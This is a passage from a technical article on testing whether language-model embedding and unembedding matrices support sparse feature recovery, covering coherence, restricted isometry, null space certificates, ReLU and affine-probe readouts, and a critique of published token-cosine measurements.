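which holds for unit columns and any k ≥ m. The proof averages over all the m-column subsets of a k-column set. With m = 2, this is the familiar bound (k − 1)μ.

A matrix with 32,000 columns has 5.5 × 10¹² sets of three columns, and a machine that checks a billion sets a second could check them all in an hour and a half. In the random example with d = 4,096, δ_3 is about 0.14, so the bound establishes δ_2k < 0.707 up to k = 5, compared with k = 4 from coherence. Checking all sets of four would take the same machine 1.4 years.

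### One given weight matrix

NP-hardness describes the difficulty of testing a whole family of matrices, so it cannot show that a particular embedding matrix is hard to test. For example, a matrix with two columns at cosine 0.9 is easy to reject. Bandeira and colleagues note that some matrices are also easy to certify by using coherence when k is small.

The average-case results are more relevant to trained matrices. Any certificate for W also covers every subset of its columns, since removing columns cannot raise δ_k. If a few thousand tokens have close neighbours and the remaining columns look like independent random directions, certifying the whole matrix includes certifying the near-random part, which is probably about as hard as certifying a random matrix. But that part only resembles a random matrix. Ding and colleagues' argument depends on the Gaussian distribution, and training may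 leave regularities that a specialised certificate could exploit.

The theorems are also asymptotic, so they are of little use for predicting running times at the size of a real model. The previous section's proof for a random matrix with d = 4,096 covered sets of 26 columns. Here k²/d is 26²/4,096, or about 0.17, and n^0.17 is less than 6, so the constants and logarithms missing from the formula clearly dominate. A rough direct estimate is that the algorithm of Koiran and Zouzias would have to check sets of at least a dozen columns to certify this case, and there are more than 10⁴⁵ such sets.

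### Searching for a bad set of columns

Showing that a matrix fails can be much easier than showing that it passes, because one bad set of columns is enough. Finding the eigenvalues of a 26-by-26 block takes a fraction of a millisecond. If b is the largest eigenvalue found and a is the smallest, then δ_k is at least (b − a)/(b + a) however the matrix is rescaled, even if a and b come from different sets of columns.

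Random sampling is a poor way to find sets of columns that are far from orthogonal. Suppose ten of the 32,000 columns have a cosine of 0.4 with one another and all other pairs are nearly orthogonal. The Gram block of those ten has eigenvalues of 4.6 and 0.6, so δ_10 is at least 0.77 at any scale, and the δ_2k guarantee fails for k = 5. Among a million random sets of ten columns, about four contain two of these correlated columns, and almost certainly none contains three. The sample would therefore give a value of about 0.4 for δ_10, and the guarantee would appear to hold.

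A sampled value is a lower bound on δ_k, so a small one does not certify that δ_k is small. It is still evidence about typical sets. If none of a million random sets fails, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about three sets in a million fail. But this could still leave 10³³ bad sets of ten, and the features active on real inputs are not chosen uniformly at random.

A directed search does much better. The simplest one tests each column together with the k − 1 columns that have the largest absolute cosines with it, which the Babel computation has already found. It checks only 32,000 blocks and finds the ten bad columns above immediately.

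Greedy growth can find sets whose members are not all close to a single column. Start with a bad pair and the unit vector x on it that W stretches or shrinks most, and let λ = ‖Wx‖². For each unit column w_j outside the set, compute c = w_jᵀWx. Mixing x with feature j can change λ to

(λ + 1 ± √((λ − 1)² + 4c²))/2,

with the plus sign for stretching and the minus sign for shrinking. Either way, the best column to add is the one with the largest |c|. We then recompute x on the enlarged set and repeat. For example, the icosahedron directions (0, 1, φ) and (0, 1, −φ), scaled to unit length, give λ = 0.553 when added. For (1, −φ, 0), c² is 0.4, and the formula gives 0.106. That is exactly the smallest eigenvalue of any three of the six directions.

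We can also treat the search as finding a sparse eigenvector. Tillmann and Pfetsch connect the largest eigenvalue over all k-column blocks to sparse principal component analysis, a standard problem in statistics. This problem is also NP-hard, but heuristics are good enough for a search because every vector they return gives a valid bound. One common method multiplies a vector x by the Gram matrix G, keeps the k largest entries, rescales to unit length and repeats. To look for small eigenvalues, we replace G by tI − G, with t larger than any eigenvalue found. Each step needs only two multiplications by W, so we can try thousands of starting points.

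Failing to find a bad set doesn't certify the property either, because the search may have missed one. When the matrices are large enough, no known fast method finds bad sets such as hidden cliques or the planted vectors of Ding and colleagues.

Finding a bad set also does not show that basis pursuit fails. To show that, we need a null vector (one that W sends to zero) in which some k entries hold at least half the absolute sum. We can search for one by fixing k positions and signs and solving a linear program for the null vector with the most weight there. We then switch to the k entries of the result that are largest in absolute value, with their signs, and repeat. The share held by the k chosen entries never falls. If it reaches one half, those entries form a sparse vector that basis pursuit cannot be relied on to recover.

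### Certificates that a computer can find

Some certificates work with the null space property directly, so folding in normalisation weights does not affect them. *On Verifiable Sufficient Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery via ℓ1 Minimization* (Iouditski and Nemirovski, 2008) derives a family of these certificates from linear programming.

The simplest case asks how cheaply the other columns can imitate one column. Let R_i be the smallest sum of absolute coefficients with which the other columns reproduce w_i exactly, and let R be the smallest R_i. If v is a vector that W sends to zero and v_i is not zero, then dividing v by v_i shows how to write w_i using the other columns. The absolute values of the other entries therefore add up to at least R|v_i|. So no entry holds more than 1/(1 + R) of the absolute sum, and k entries together hold less than half if

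k < (1 + R)/2.

Basis pursuit then recovers every k-sparse vector. For unit columns, R is at least 1/μ, because the inner product of w_i with its imitation must equal 1 and each unit of coefficient magnitude contributes at most μ. The coherence guarantee is therefore a special case, and R can be much larger than 1/μ. For the random matrix with d = 4,096 and n = 32,000, a heuristic calculation puts R at about 32, which guarantees recovery up to k = 16, compared with k = 5 from coherence.

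Each R_i is a linear program with 4,096 equations and 31,999 unknowns. A standard solver might take 50 steps of about d²n multiplications each. At roughly three seconds per program on the processor assumed earlier, all 32,000 programs would take about a day. With 34 million atoms, the same computation would take around three thousand years.

Most of the linear programs are often unnecessary. If μ_i is the largest absolute cosine between w_i and any other column, R_i is at least 1/μ_i, so only columns with a close neighbour need a linear program. In the random matrix with one pair at cosine 0.9, certifying k = 5 requires every R_i to exceed 9. The other 31,998 columns have cosines of at most 0.094, so they pass without a linear program. For the two close columns, R_i should be about 15, since the neighbour contributes nothing to the part of the column orthogonal to it. The close pair had reduced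 the guarantee from k = 5 to k = 1, and two short linear programs therefore restore it, which no test based on δ_2k could do.

Iouditski and Nemirovski's full method searches for a d-by-n matrix Y that makes YᵀW close to the identity. The columns of Y act as linear probes, one for each feature. If Wx = 0, then x = (I − YᵀW)x. So if the k largest absolute entries in each column of I − YᵀW add up to less than 1/2, no k entries of x can make up half the sum of its absolute values. They prove that this method cannot certify any k above 2√(2d), which is 181 for d = 4,096, unless W is nearly square. The optimization problem has 131 million unknowns, and the matrix I − YᵀW has a billion entries.

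d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui (2008), in *Testing the Nullspace Property using Semidefinite Programming*, bound α_k in another way. Computing α_k means maximising yᵀx over null vectors x and vectors y that pick out k entries. They replace the products of entries of x and y by the entries of one large matrix, which must have no negative eigenvalues, and drop the requirement that it have rank one. The resulting problem is convex, and its maximum can only be larger than α_k, so a maximum below 1/2 is a certificate. Sampling vectors from the solution also gives lower bounds on α_k, which can refute the null space property.

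In their experiments, the semidefinite bounds were slightly better than the linear-programming ones, but both have the same limit of order √d. The semidefinite method requires far more computation. For 32,000 tokens, its matrix has 64,000 rows and columns and fills 16 gigabytes. A solver that decomposes this matrix at every step would need about half a minute or more per step, and it usually takes thousands of steps.

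| Certificate, for the random matrix with d = 4,096 and n = 32,000 | k for which basis pursuit succeeds | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 5 | Under a second |
| Babel function | At least 7 | About a second |
| δ_3, extended to larger sets | 5 | 1.5 hours |
| R, from one linear program per column | About 16 | About a day |
| Full linear program of Iouditski and Nemirovski | At least about 16, at most 181 | 131 million unknowns |
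| Semidefinite program of d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui | Of order √d at most | A matrix with 64,000 rows |

All of these certificates allow signal entries of either sign. *Verifiable conditions of ℓ1-recovery for sparse signals with sign restrictions* (Juditsky, Kılınç Karzan and Nemirovski, 2009) gives separate computable conditions for signals in which some entries have known signs, such as feature strengths that are never negative.

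## Checks that fit the readout a network uses

Basis pursuit solves for all the features together, so a guarantee for it has to rule out every way in which one set of columns can substitute for another. A network layer reads features one at a time, since each neuron takes an inner product with h, adds an offset and applies a ReLU independently of the other neurons. To check one neuron, we only need the worst interference that k active features can cause in its inner product. We can find this by sorting n numbers, whereas the restricted isometry and null space properties have no check this simple.

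### A threshold for each feature

Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse the readout ReLU(WᵀWx + b) when every entry of x is 0 or 1. The readout succeeds if its positive entries are exactly those of the active features. They define k(W) as the largest k for which a single offset vector b makes the readout succeed for every binary x with at most k ones.

Before the ReLU, entry i of the readout is

‖w_i‖²x_i + Σ (w_iᵀw_j)x_j + b_i, summed over j ≠ i.

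Let P_i(k) be the sum of the k largest positive inner products between w_i and the other columns. Let N_i(k) be the sum of the absolute values of the k most negative ones. If fewer than k have a given sign, the corresponding sum includes all of them.

When feature i is inactive, the entry can rise as high as P_i(k) + b_i, and it must not be positive. When feature i is active, at most k − 1 others are active with it, so the entry can fall as low as ‖w_i‖² − N_i(k − 1) + b_i, and it must stay above zero. The offset therefore has to satisfy

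P_i(k) ≤ −b_i < ‖w_i‖² − N_i(k − 1).

Such an offset exists exactly when

P_i(k) + N_i(k − 1) < ‖w_i‖²,

and k(W) is the largest k for which this holds for every i. The block computation for the Babel function needs only one change, which is to keep the largest positive and the most negative entries of each row separately. For 32,000 tokens it still takes about a second.

The three colour directions show how much the signs of the inner products matter. Each pair has an inner product of −1/2, so P_i is 0 and the criterion becomes (k − 1)/2 < 1, which gives k(W) = 2. Yellow has inner products of 1/2 with red, 1/2 with green and −1 with blue, so with b = 0 the ReLU leaves exactly red and green. Basis pursuit without a sign restriction fails on the same input. Replacing the blue direction with its opposite lowers k(W) to 1, because red and green now add up to the third direction, but doesn't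 change the mutual coherence or the null space property.

A trained layer already has offsets b_i, so the double inequality above is more informative than k(W) because it gives the largest k for which those offsets work. The layer may also read feature i with a vector v_i other than w_i. The derivation still holds if v_iᵀw_j replaces w_iᵀw_j and v_iᵀw_i replaces ‖w_i‖².

The gap between the two sides of the criterion measures tolerance to noise. With −b_i in the middle of its allowed range, a column w_i of unit length still gives the right answer if the error in h has norm less than half the gap. The gap shrinks when features differ in strength. If active strengths lie between α and 1, the weakest active feature contributes α‖w_i‖², and the criterion becomes P_i(k) + N_i(k − 1) < α‖w_i‖². A layer that must detect features at a tenth of full strength can therefore tolerate only a tenth of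 the interference.

### Comparison with coherence

For W with unit-length columns, let k′(W) be the largest k for which the Babel function μ₁ satisfies μ₁(k − 1) < 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that k(W) is at most k′(W) and at least half of k′(W), rounded down.

Both bounds follow from counting entries in a row of the Gram matrix. For the upper bound, the k − 1 largest absolute values come from at most k − 1 entries of each sign, so their sum can't exceed P_i(k) + N_i(k − 1). For the lower bound, P_i(k) + N_i(k − 1) adds at most 2k − 1 different entries, so it can't exceed μ₁(2k − 1), which is below 1 if 2k ≤ k′(W).

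Tropp's condition for basis pursuit, μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1, also implies the criterion for k(W). Any sparsity that coherence or the Babel function guarantees for basis pursuit is therefore safe for the ReLU readout too, as long as x is binary. For basis pursuit these guarantees are often very pessimistic, but for the ReLU readout they can be exact. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that every equiangular tight frame with n > d + 1 has

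k(W) = ⌊k′(W)/2⌋, where k′(W) = ⌈1/μ⌉.

This equals the coherence guarantee, the largest k with (2k − 1)μ < 1. The proof shows that at most one row of the Gram matrix can have a very lopsided mix of signs, so some row has enough positive and enough negative entries for both worst cases to occur in full.

The icosahedron matrix has 1/μ = √5, so k′(W) = 3 and k(W) = 1. A threshold readout fails at k = 2. When all directions are scaled to unit length, (0, 1, φ) has an inner product of 0.447 with both (1, φ, 0) and (φ, 0, 1), and −0.447 with (0, 1, −φ). If (1, φ, 0) and (φ, 0, 1) are active, the reading for the inactive (0, 1, φ) is 0.894. If (0, 1, φ) and (0, 1, −φ) are active, the reading for (0, 1, φ) is only 0.553, so no threshold can mark it inactive in the first case and active in the second.

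For a frame that meets the Welch bound with d = 4,096 and n = 32,000, 1/μ is about 68.5, so k(W) = 34. With 34 active features, the readout tolerates an error in h of length only about 0.011, compared with 0.26 at 17 active features. If strengths can be as low as 0.1, the frame is safe only up to k = 3.

For a matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries with n ≥ d ≥ 100, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that, with probability at least 90 percent,

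⌊½√(d / ln(40n²))⌋ ≤ k′(W) ≤ ⌈(3/2)√(5d)⌉.

At our example size, these bounds are 6 and 215, so k(W) is between 3 and 215. By direct estimate, P_i(9) + N_i(8) is about 0.99 in a typical row of a random matrix with unit columns, and it exceeds 1 in a substantial fraction of the 32,000 rows. The union bound used earlier for the Babel function guarantees k = 7. Together, these results narrow k(W) to 7 or 8.

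If one pair of columns has a cosine of 0.9, k(W) falls to 1, because 0.9 plus the largest ordinary cosine of each sign exceeds 1. Basis pursuit recovers every 2-sparse vector from this matrix, but the network's simpler readout doesn't. Only two rows fail, however, and the other 31,998 features remain readable up to about k = 7, even when one of the close pair is active. A layer with 16,384 neurons can read at most 16,384 features in this way, so the failing rows may not be among those it reads. A report should therefore give the distribution of the largest safe k over rows as well as the minimum.

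### When the active features are random

A small k(W) means that some combination of features causes an error, but that combination may never occur. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example using a frame of 50 directions in 25 dimensions. Its coherence is 1/7, so k(W) = 3, yet the readout recovers the support of one vector with six active features.

Their typical-case theorem keeps W fixed and makes each feature active independently with probability p. The offset is

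b_i = −½‖w_i‖² − p Σ w_iᵀw_j, summed over j ≠ i,

which places the threshold halfway between the average readings for an inactive and an active feature. Entry i then equals

‖w_i‖²(x_i − ½) + Σ (w_iᵀw_j)(x_j − p).

For unit columns, the reading is right whenever the last sum is smaller than 1/2 in absolute value. The sum has mean zero, each of its terms is at most μ in size, and its variance is at most p‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the most by which W can stretch any vector. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent terms, limits the probability of an error in feature i to

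2·exp(−(1/8) / (p‖W‖² + μ/6)).

Adding this up over the n features shows that the readout recovers the whole support with probability at least 1 − ε if

p ≤ (1/‖W‖²) · (1/(8 ln(2n/ε)) − μ/6).

In a tight frame of unit columns, ‖W‖² has its smallest possible value, n/d. The expected number of active features, pn, can then be as large as d(1/(8 ln(2n/ε)) − μ/6). This limit is of order d/log n when the coherence μ is well below 1/log n, whereas worst-case guarantees cover at most order √d active features.

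With d = 4,096, n = 32,000 and ε = 0.01, the first term in the bracket is 0.00798. A frame at the Welch bound has μ/6 = 0.00243, so the theorem allows about 22.7 active features on average. The eight orthonormal bases from the section on coherence allow about 22, and they certainly exist. For a random matrix with μ near 0.094, μ/6 is 0.0157, so the bracket is negative and the theorem gives no guarantee. At this size, it gives one only if the matrix's coherence is below 0.048.

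For the ideal frame, the typical-case theorem adds almost nothing to the worst-case one at this width. If 22.7 features are active on average, the chance that more than 34 are active is about 1 percent, and k(W) = 34 covers all the other cases. The typical-case theorem helps more in wider layers. With four times as many dimensions and features, the typical-case figure is 100, compared with 69 for the worst case.

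The random matrix lacks a guarantee mainly because the inequality is conservative. With exactly 40 active features chosen at random, the interference in one reading has a standard deviation of √40/64, or about 0.1. A Gaussian estimate gives about a 0.7 percent chance that at least one of the 32,000 readings falls on the wrong side of 1/2. Vompa tested estimates of this kind in simulations with up to 512 dimensions and 4,096 random directions. As failures became rare, the observed failure rate converged on the Gaussian estimate.

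The spectral norm can also make the theorem too restrictive. If the cosines between columns average just 0.01, ‖W‖² is at least 321, compared with 7.8 for a tight frame, and the theorem allows fewer than one active feature on average. But the offset already cancels the average interference from the component the columns share. The proof replaces the sum of squared inner products in each row with the larger quantity ‖W‖². For a given matrix, we can use the row sums instead, which takes little extra computation.

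Recovering strengths is harder than detecting which features are active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues double the ReLU's output to estimate x and bound the largest error by δ, if

p ≤ (1/‖W‖²) · (δ²/(8 ln(2n/ε)) − δμ/6).

For the ideal frame in our example, requiring an error of at most 0.5 in every entry reduces the allowed average number of active features from 22.7 to 3.2, and the theorem gives no guarantee for errors below about 0.3.

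All these figures assume that features are active independently and with equal probability. In real text, features that interfere with the same reading in the same direction may tend to occur together, and the variance used in the proof would then be too small.

### The best possible probe

A feature that can't be detected using its own column may still be readable with a different vector. An affine probe takes an inner product with a freely chosen vector and then applies a threshold. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) ask how many features can be active before no such probe can detect feature i in every binary x.

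A linear probe can detect whether feature i is on exactly when a hyperplane separates the activations with the feature on from those with it off. For two finite sets of points, such a hyperplane exists exactly when no weighted average of points in one set equals a weighted average of points in the other. With at most s active features, the averages of the "on" activations have the form w_i + Σu_jw_j, where each u_j is between 0 and 1 and the u_j sum to at most s − 1. The averages of the "off" activations have the form Σv_jw_j, where the v_j sum to at most s. Setting the two equal and writing z = v − u gives w_i = Σz_jw_j. The probe therefore fails when w_i is a linear combination of the other columns with small enough coefficients.

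Borobia and colleagues compute the cost of the cheapest imitation as

κ_i = min over z of max(Σz_j⁺, 1 + Σz_j⁻), subject to Σz_jw_j = w_i and |z_j| ≤ 1,

where z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of z_j, and all the sums leave out feature i. Some affine probe detects feature i at sparsity s exactly when κ_i > s. If no z meets the constraints, κ_i is infinite and a probe works at every sparsity. For the three colours, the only way to make red is minus green minus blue, so κ is 3 and probes work for up to two active colours, as the simple readout does.

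The minimisation is a linear program, and solving it once covers every sparsity for that feature. It is nearly the same program as the one for R_i in the previous section, the smallest absolute sum with which the other columns reproduce w_i. Since the larger of two numbers is at least their average, κ_i ≥ (1 + R_i)/2. Any k that R certifies for basis pursuit is therefore also safe for affine probes on binary x. This gives k of about 16 for the random matrix, roughly twice the value when the columns themselves are used as probes. For the matrix with a close pair, it gives about 7 instead of 1. The probe for a column in the close pair mostly uses the part of that column orthogonal to its neighbour, which has length 0.44. A probe that uses only this part amplifies noise about 2.3 times.

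Like the null space property, κ_i stays the same when an invertible matrix multiplies W, so it doesn't matter whether normalisation weights have been folded in. Adding a shared vector to every column never lowers κ_i if that vector lies outside the columns' span, because it only adds a constraint on z. For example, giving the three colours a third coordinate of 3 lowers k(W) from 2 to 1 but makes κ infinite, since the three columns are then independent. A poor k(W) for an uncentred matrix may therefore disappear once we test the vectors that the next layer uses. However, a shared vector inside the span can lower κ_i. Adding (10, 0) to the original colour directions reduces κ for red from 3 to about 1.16.

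When a probe is impossible, the program's solution provides a certificate that anyone can check without trusting the solver. Take (0, 1, φ) in the icosahedron matrix as the feature to detect, with at most two features active. These two weighted averages of activations are equal:

| Feature (0, 1, φ) | Active features | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| On | (0, 1, φ) alone | 0.691 |
| On | (0, 1, φ) and (1, −φ, 0) | 0.309 |
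| Off | (φ, 0, 1) and (−φ, 0, 1) | 0.655 |
| Off | (1, φ, 0) and (φ, 0, 1) | 0.155 |
| Off | (1, φ, 0) and (−φ, 0, 1) | 0.155 |
| Off | None | 0.036 |

Up to rounding, both averages equal (0.309, 0.5, 1.618) divided by the common length of the six vectors. An affine function takes the same value at both averages, so it cannot be above the threshold for every "on" activation and below it for every "off" one. Borobia and colleagues show that d + 2 activations, five here, are always enough for such a list. The 22 binary vectors with at most two ones still all give different activations h, so a lookup table would recover every one of them.

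Each program has 2n − 1 variables and d equality constraints. Borobia and colleagues report 0.32 seconds per feature for matrices with 200 rows and 400 columns, and a few hours on ten CPU workers for all the features of their matrices with 400 rows and 800 columns. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096, the programs are similar in size to those for R_i, which we estimated would take about a day in total to solve. Rows that already pass the sorting criterion at the k of interest need no program, because a feature's own column is one possible probe.

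A faster test can show that probes fail. It uses the leverage of feature i, ℓ_i = w_iᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹w_i, which is low when the other columns can reproduce w_i with small coefficients. Borobia and colleagues prove that if ℓ_i is at most 1/2, then

κ_i ≤ 1 + √((n − 1)ℓ_i / (1 − ℓ_i)).

Computing all the leverages takes one d-by-d matrix inversion and some multiplications, which is less than a second of work in our example.

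### The price of reading features linearly

The leverage bound also limits every possible matrix. The leverages add up to d, so at least one is no larger than d/n. If n is at least 2d, some feature therefore has

κ_i ≤ 1 + √(d(n − 1)/(n − d)),

which is 1 plus the reciprocal of the Welch bound. For d = 4,096 and n = 32,000 this is 69.5. Whatever the columns and whatever the probes, some feature becomes undetectable in the worst case once 70 features can be active. As n grows, the limit approaches 1 + √d, so the width must grow at least in proportion to k².

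| Matrix with d = 4,096 and n = 32,000 | Largest k with own columns as probes, every binary x | Average number active, random x, 99 percent guarantee | Largest k with the best affine probes, every binary x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equiangular tight frame, if it exists | 34 | 22.7 | Between 34 and 69 |
| Random directions | 7 or 8 | No guarantee | At least about 16 |
| Random directions, with one pair at cosine 0.9 | 1 | No guarantee | At least about 7 |

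The lower bound on the width from Garg and colleagues, quoted in the first section, is of order (k²/log k)·log(n/k), which is stronger than the k log(n/k) for basis pursuit. In their proof, the probes are the columns of a matrix B, so BᵀW is an n-by-n matrix of rank at most d, which can be scaled to have ones on its diagonal. Noga Alon proved that a low-rank matrix of this kind must have a large off-diagonal entry. Garg and colleagues apply his theorem to every sufficiently large subset of features, then use a counting argument from graph theory to find a probe with at least 2k interfering features, each contributing more than 1/k in magnitude. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, and if that sign is positive, those k features together activate the probe at least as strongly as its own feature does. The bound holds even for binary features, and it is nearly tight because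 random feature directions in a width of order k² log n have low enough coherence to serve as their own probes.

The high-probability version replaces k² by k. For a fixed support and randomly drawn unit columns, Vompa proves that without noise, every reading is within ε of the true strength with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

With ε = 1/2, δ = 0.01 and n = 32,000, a width of 4,096 allows k = 32. This is an average over random matrices, so some may do worse. By Markov's inequality, at least 90 percent of matrices fail on at most 10 percent of supports of that size. Borobia and colleagues note that a guarantee for one fixed matrix needs extra conditions on its inner products. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' theorem gives such conditions, but a typical random matrix of this shape doesn't meet them.

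Even typical-case recovery can fail at the sparsities found in language models. Suppose 300 of a million features are active, close to the upper end of the averages that Templeton and colleagues reported, and the features have random directions in 8,192 dimensions. The interference in each reading then has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so a threshold of 1/2 would wrongly switch on about 4,500 inactive features. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more active features. If a layer of this width reads that many features reliably in one step, their directions, strengths or patterns of co-occurrence must be more favourable than assumed here.

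A network may also read out features in several steps. Vompa cites a proof by Renpu Liu and colleagues that transformers can perform iterative sparse recovery across their layers, which would free them from the limits on a single readout. Standard SAE encoders are single readouts, so they could miss features that such a network can use. Vompa tested this on layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-4B, using SAEs with 32 active features. Replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction from a one-step encoder raised the model's loss by 0.100. An encoder that used 32 steps of matching pursuit raised it by 0.041, but 16 steps of a different iterative method raised it by 0.132. So the gain depends on both the algorithm and the number of steps, and a lower loss doesn't show that the encoder found the network's own features.

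## What has been measured in embedding and unembedding matrices

Researchers have computed cosines between token vectors in dozens of open language models. Most of the published figures are averages or something close to a percentile, which describe ordinary pairs of tokens, but the coherence guarantee depends on the single largest absolute cosine. That cosine is at least as large as the root-mean-square cosine, so an average can show that it is large but not that it is small. Each published figure therefore puts an upper limit on the sparsity k that coherence could guarantee for that matrix.

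### Cosines between token embeddings

Guha computed the cosine between every pair of token embeddings in 45 open models and summarised each model by the mean plus two standard deviations. This is roughly the 98th percentile, since 97.7 percent of values in a normal distribution lie below that point. Guha chose it as a heuristic boundary between unrelated tokens, which make up the bulk of the distribution, and related tokens, which form the long right tail.

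The same figure gives a lower bound on μ. Let c be the mean cosine and s the standard deviation, so the mean squared cosine is c² + s². If c + 2s = t, the mean squared cosine is at least t²/5, so μ is at least t/√5.

| Model | Width d | Mean plus two standard deviations | Same figure for random directions, 2/√d | Smallest possible μ | Largest k that coherence could guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
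| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.0645 | 0.031 | 0.029 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2,880 | 0.230 | 0.037 | 0.103 | 5 |
| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | 0.999 | 0.036 | 0.447 | 1 |

The models fall into two classes, with the figure below 0.1 in 31 of them and above 0.2 in the other 14. Guha reports that mean cosines in the higher class are typically between 0.1 and 0.9, and concludes that these embeddings are not nearly orthogonal.

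That conclusion depends on leaving the columns uncentred. If unit columns have a mean cosine of c, their average has a length of about √c, so a mean cosine of 0.25 implies a shared component half as long as each column. Centring would remove this component, and the remaining cosines might resemble those in the low class. Guha's figures don't show whether a matrix's tokens are crowded together or well spread around a common vector.

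Nearly all the models in the high class are tied, using one matrix as both embedding and unembedding. Cosines in tied matrices resemble those in separate unembedding matrices, and Guha suggests that serving both purposes discourages the near-orthogonality seen in separate embeddings. Another possible reason is that training tends to add a shared vector to unembedding matrices, which in a tied model would also be present in the embedding.

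Tying does not fully explain the split. Some untied models are in the high class, and a few tied ones, including larger Gemma models, are in the low class. Among the Gemma 3 models, the figure falls from 0.416 at a width of 640 to 0.202 at 1,152, 0.086 at 3,840 and 0.074 at 5,376. The high-class models are generally narrower, so comparing existing models can't separate the effect of tying from that of size.

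*DB-KSVD* (2025), a paper on dictionary learning, leaves the restricted isometry of transformer embeddings to future research. For the high class, the mean cosine already answers part of that question. Among all sets of k columns, at least one has an average cosine of c or more. Adding up its columns shows that its Gram block has an eigenvalue of at least 1 + (k − 1)c. The eigenvalues of a k-column block of unit vectors sum to k, so another is at most 1 − c. Even after the best rescaling of the matrix, δ_k is therefore at least

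kc / (2 + (k − 2)c).

If the mean cosine between columns is 0.1, the restricted isometry constant exceeds 0.707 at 44 columns, so the recovery guarantee that requires δ_2k < 0.707 cannot hold for k = 22 or above. If the mean cosine is 0.3, the constant exceeds that threshold at 12 columns, and the guarantee cannot hold for k = 6 or above. These limits apply to the uncentred matrix, and centring might remove them.

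### Does training pack vectors better than chance?

Guha argues that training fits far more nearly orthogonal vectors into a space than random placement would. The argument starts from simulations. For various numbers of random unit vectors in various dimensions, Guha drew 1,000 sets and recorded the lowest value that the largest cosine reached in any of them. A formula fitted these values closely:

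largest cosine ≈ √(3.03 · ln(n) / d).

Inserting Llama 2 7B's figure of 0.0645 and its width of 4,096 gives n ≈ 277. The model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so Guha concludes that gradient descent produces arrangements far better than chance.

The comparison mixes two statistics. The formula describes the largest cosine among all pairs, but many of the model's pairs exceed 0.0645. If the bulk of the distribution is normal, about 2.3 percent of the 512 million pairs do, or about 12 million. A valid comparison would need the model's largest cosine. The formula predicts about 0.088 for 32,000 random directions of this width, so Llama 2 7B's largest cosine would have to be below that to be lower than expected by chance.

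By Guha's statistic, the mean plus two standard deviations of the pairwise cosines, vectors in trained matrices are less nearly orthogonal than random directions. Cosines between random directions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, so the statistic is 2/√d, or 0.031 at Llama 2 7B's width, about half that model's value of 0.0645. Only about 9,000 pairs of 32,000 random directions would have a cosine above 0.0645, compared with some 12 million pairs in the trained matrix. All 45 models exceed the random value for their width, and the closest, Phi 2, exceeds it by a factor of 1.4.

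A single number cannot separate the part of this excess due to a wider spread of cosines from the part due to a shift in their mean. Guha's plots show a slight shift to the right and a longer right tail. Centring would reduce the shift but not necessarily the tail.

Guha also observes that wider models in the low class have lower values, and interprets this as a tendency towards stricter orthogonality in larger models. But the random value also falls with width, and relative to it the widest models are less orthogonal than the narrower ones. The four low-class models with widths up to 2,560 have values 1.4 to 1.7 times the random value, while the seven with widths of 7,168 or more have values 2.0 to 4.5 times the random value.

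Gradient descent can pack vectors much better than chance when the loss penalises large inner products, but next-token prediction has no such penalty. Guha started from random unit vectors and minimised the sum of their inner products, each raised to a power between 40 and 60, which mostly penalises the largest ones. For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the formula fitted to the results gives a largest cosine of about 0.025. A matrix with that coherence would guarantee k = 20, compared with 5 for random directions and 34 at the Welch bound.

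Guha uses these optimised vectors to derive a "representational capacity" of about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B. This is an estimate of how many vectors could fit in the space if no pair had a cosine above 0.0645, extrapolated from experiments with at most 32,000 vectors. Even if the extrapolation holds, the estimate doesn't describe how the model arranges its own token vectors. Millions of pairs of those have cosines above 0.0645.

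### Average overlaps in unembedding matrices

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied unembedding matrices, which they call language-model heads. The matrices came from OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. For each matrix, they scaled the token vectors to unit length, computed the absolute cosine for every pair, and recorded the mean and variance. From these they calculated the mean squared cosine, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/d as the width d grew. The data were noisy, and the researchers did not fit a line to them.

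Scaling of this kind is weak evidence of how well training arranges the vectors, because the squared cosine between random directions also averages exactly 1/d. No set of n unit vectors can have a mean squared cosine below the square of the Welch bound, which is close to 1/d when n is much larger than d. The result shows that the average overlap stays within a moderate factor of this minimum.

A small mean square also puts almost no upper limit on μ. In the earlier example of 32,000 random directions, a single pair with cosine 0.9 reduced the guarantee to k = 1. Even 10,000 such pairs would raise the mean square by only about 6 percent, a change too small to detect in noisy data.

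The mean square is a reasonable statistic for explaining why a model's loss falls as its width grows, which was Liu and colleagues' aim. They argue that each overlap adds to the average loss in proportion to its square. In their fit to real models, the width-dependent part of the loss falls as d to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. A few thousand confusable pairs hardly affect the average loss over text, but they determine a guarantee that must cover every pair.

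The resemblance to equiangular tight frames appeared in their toy models, which compress up to 10,240 artificial features into a smaller space and reconstruct them. Feature vectors longer than 1, which mostly represented frequent features, had mean squared cosines close to the square of the Welch bound. The variance of their absolute cosines would be zero in a perfect frame. It was usually lower than for random vectors, but could be higher when feature frequencies were very unequal.

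The rare features, by contrast, all had mean squared cosines above 1/d. In some runs these were close to 1, so the matrices from those runs had very high coherence as a whole. Ivanitskiy and colleagues likewise describe only the columns of the more frequent features as resembling such a frame.

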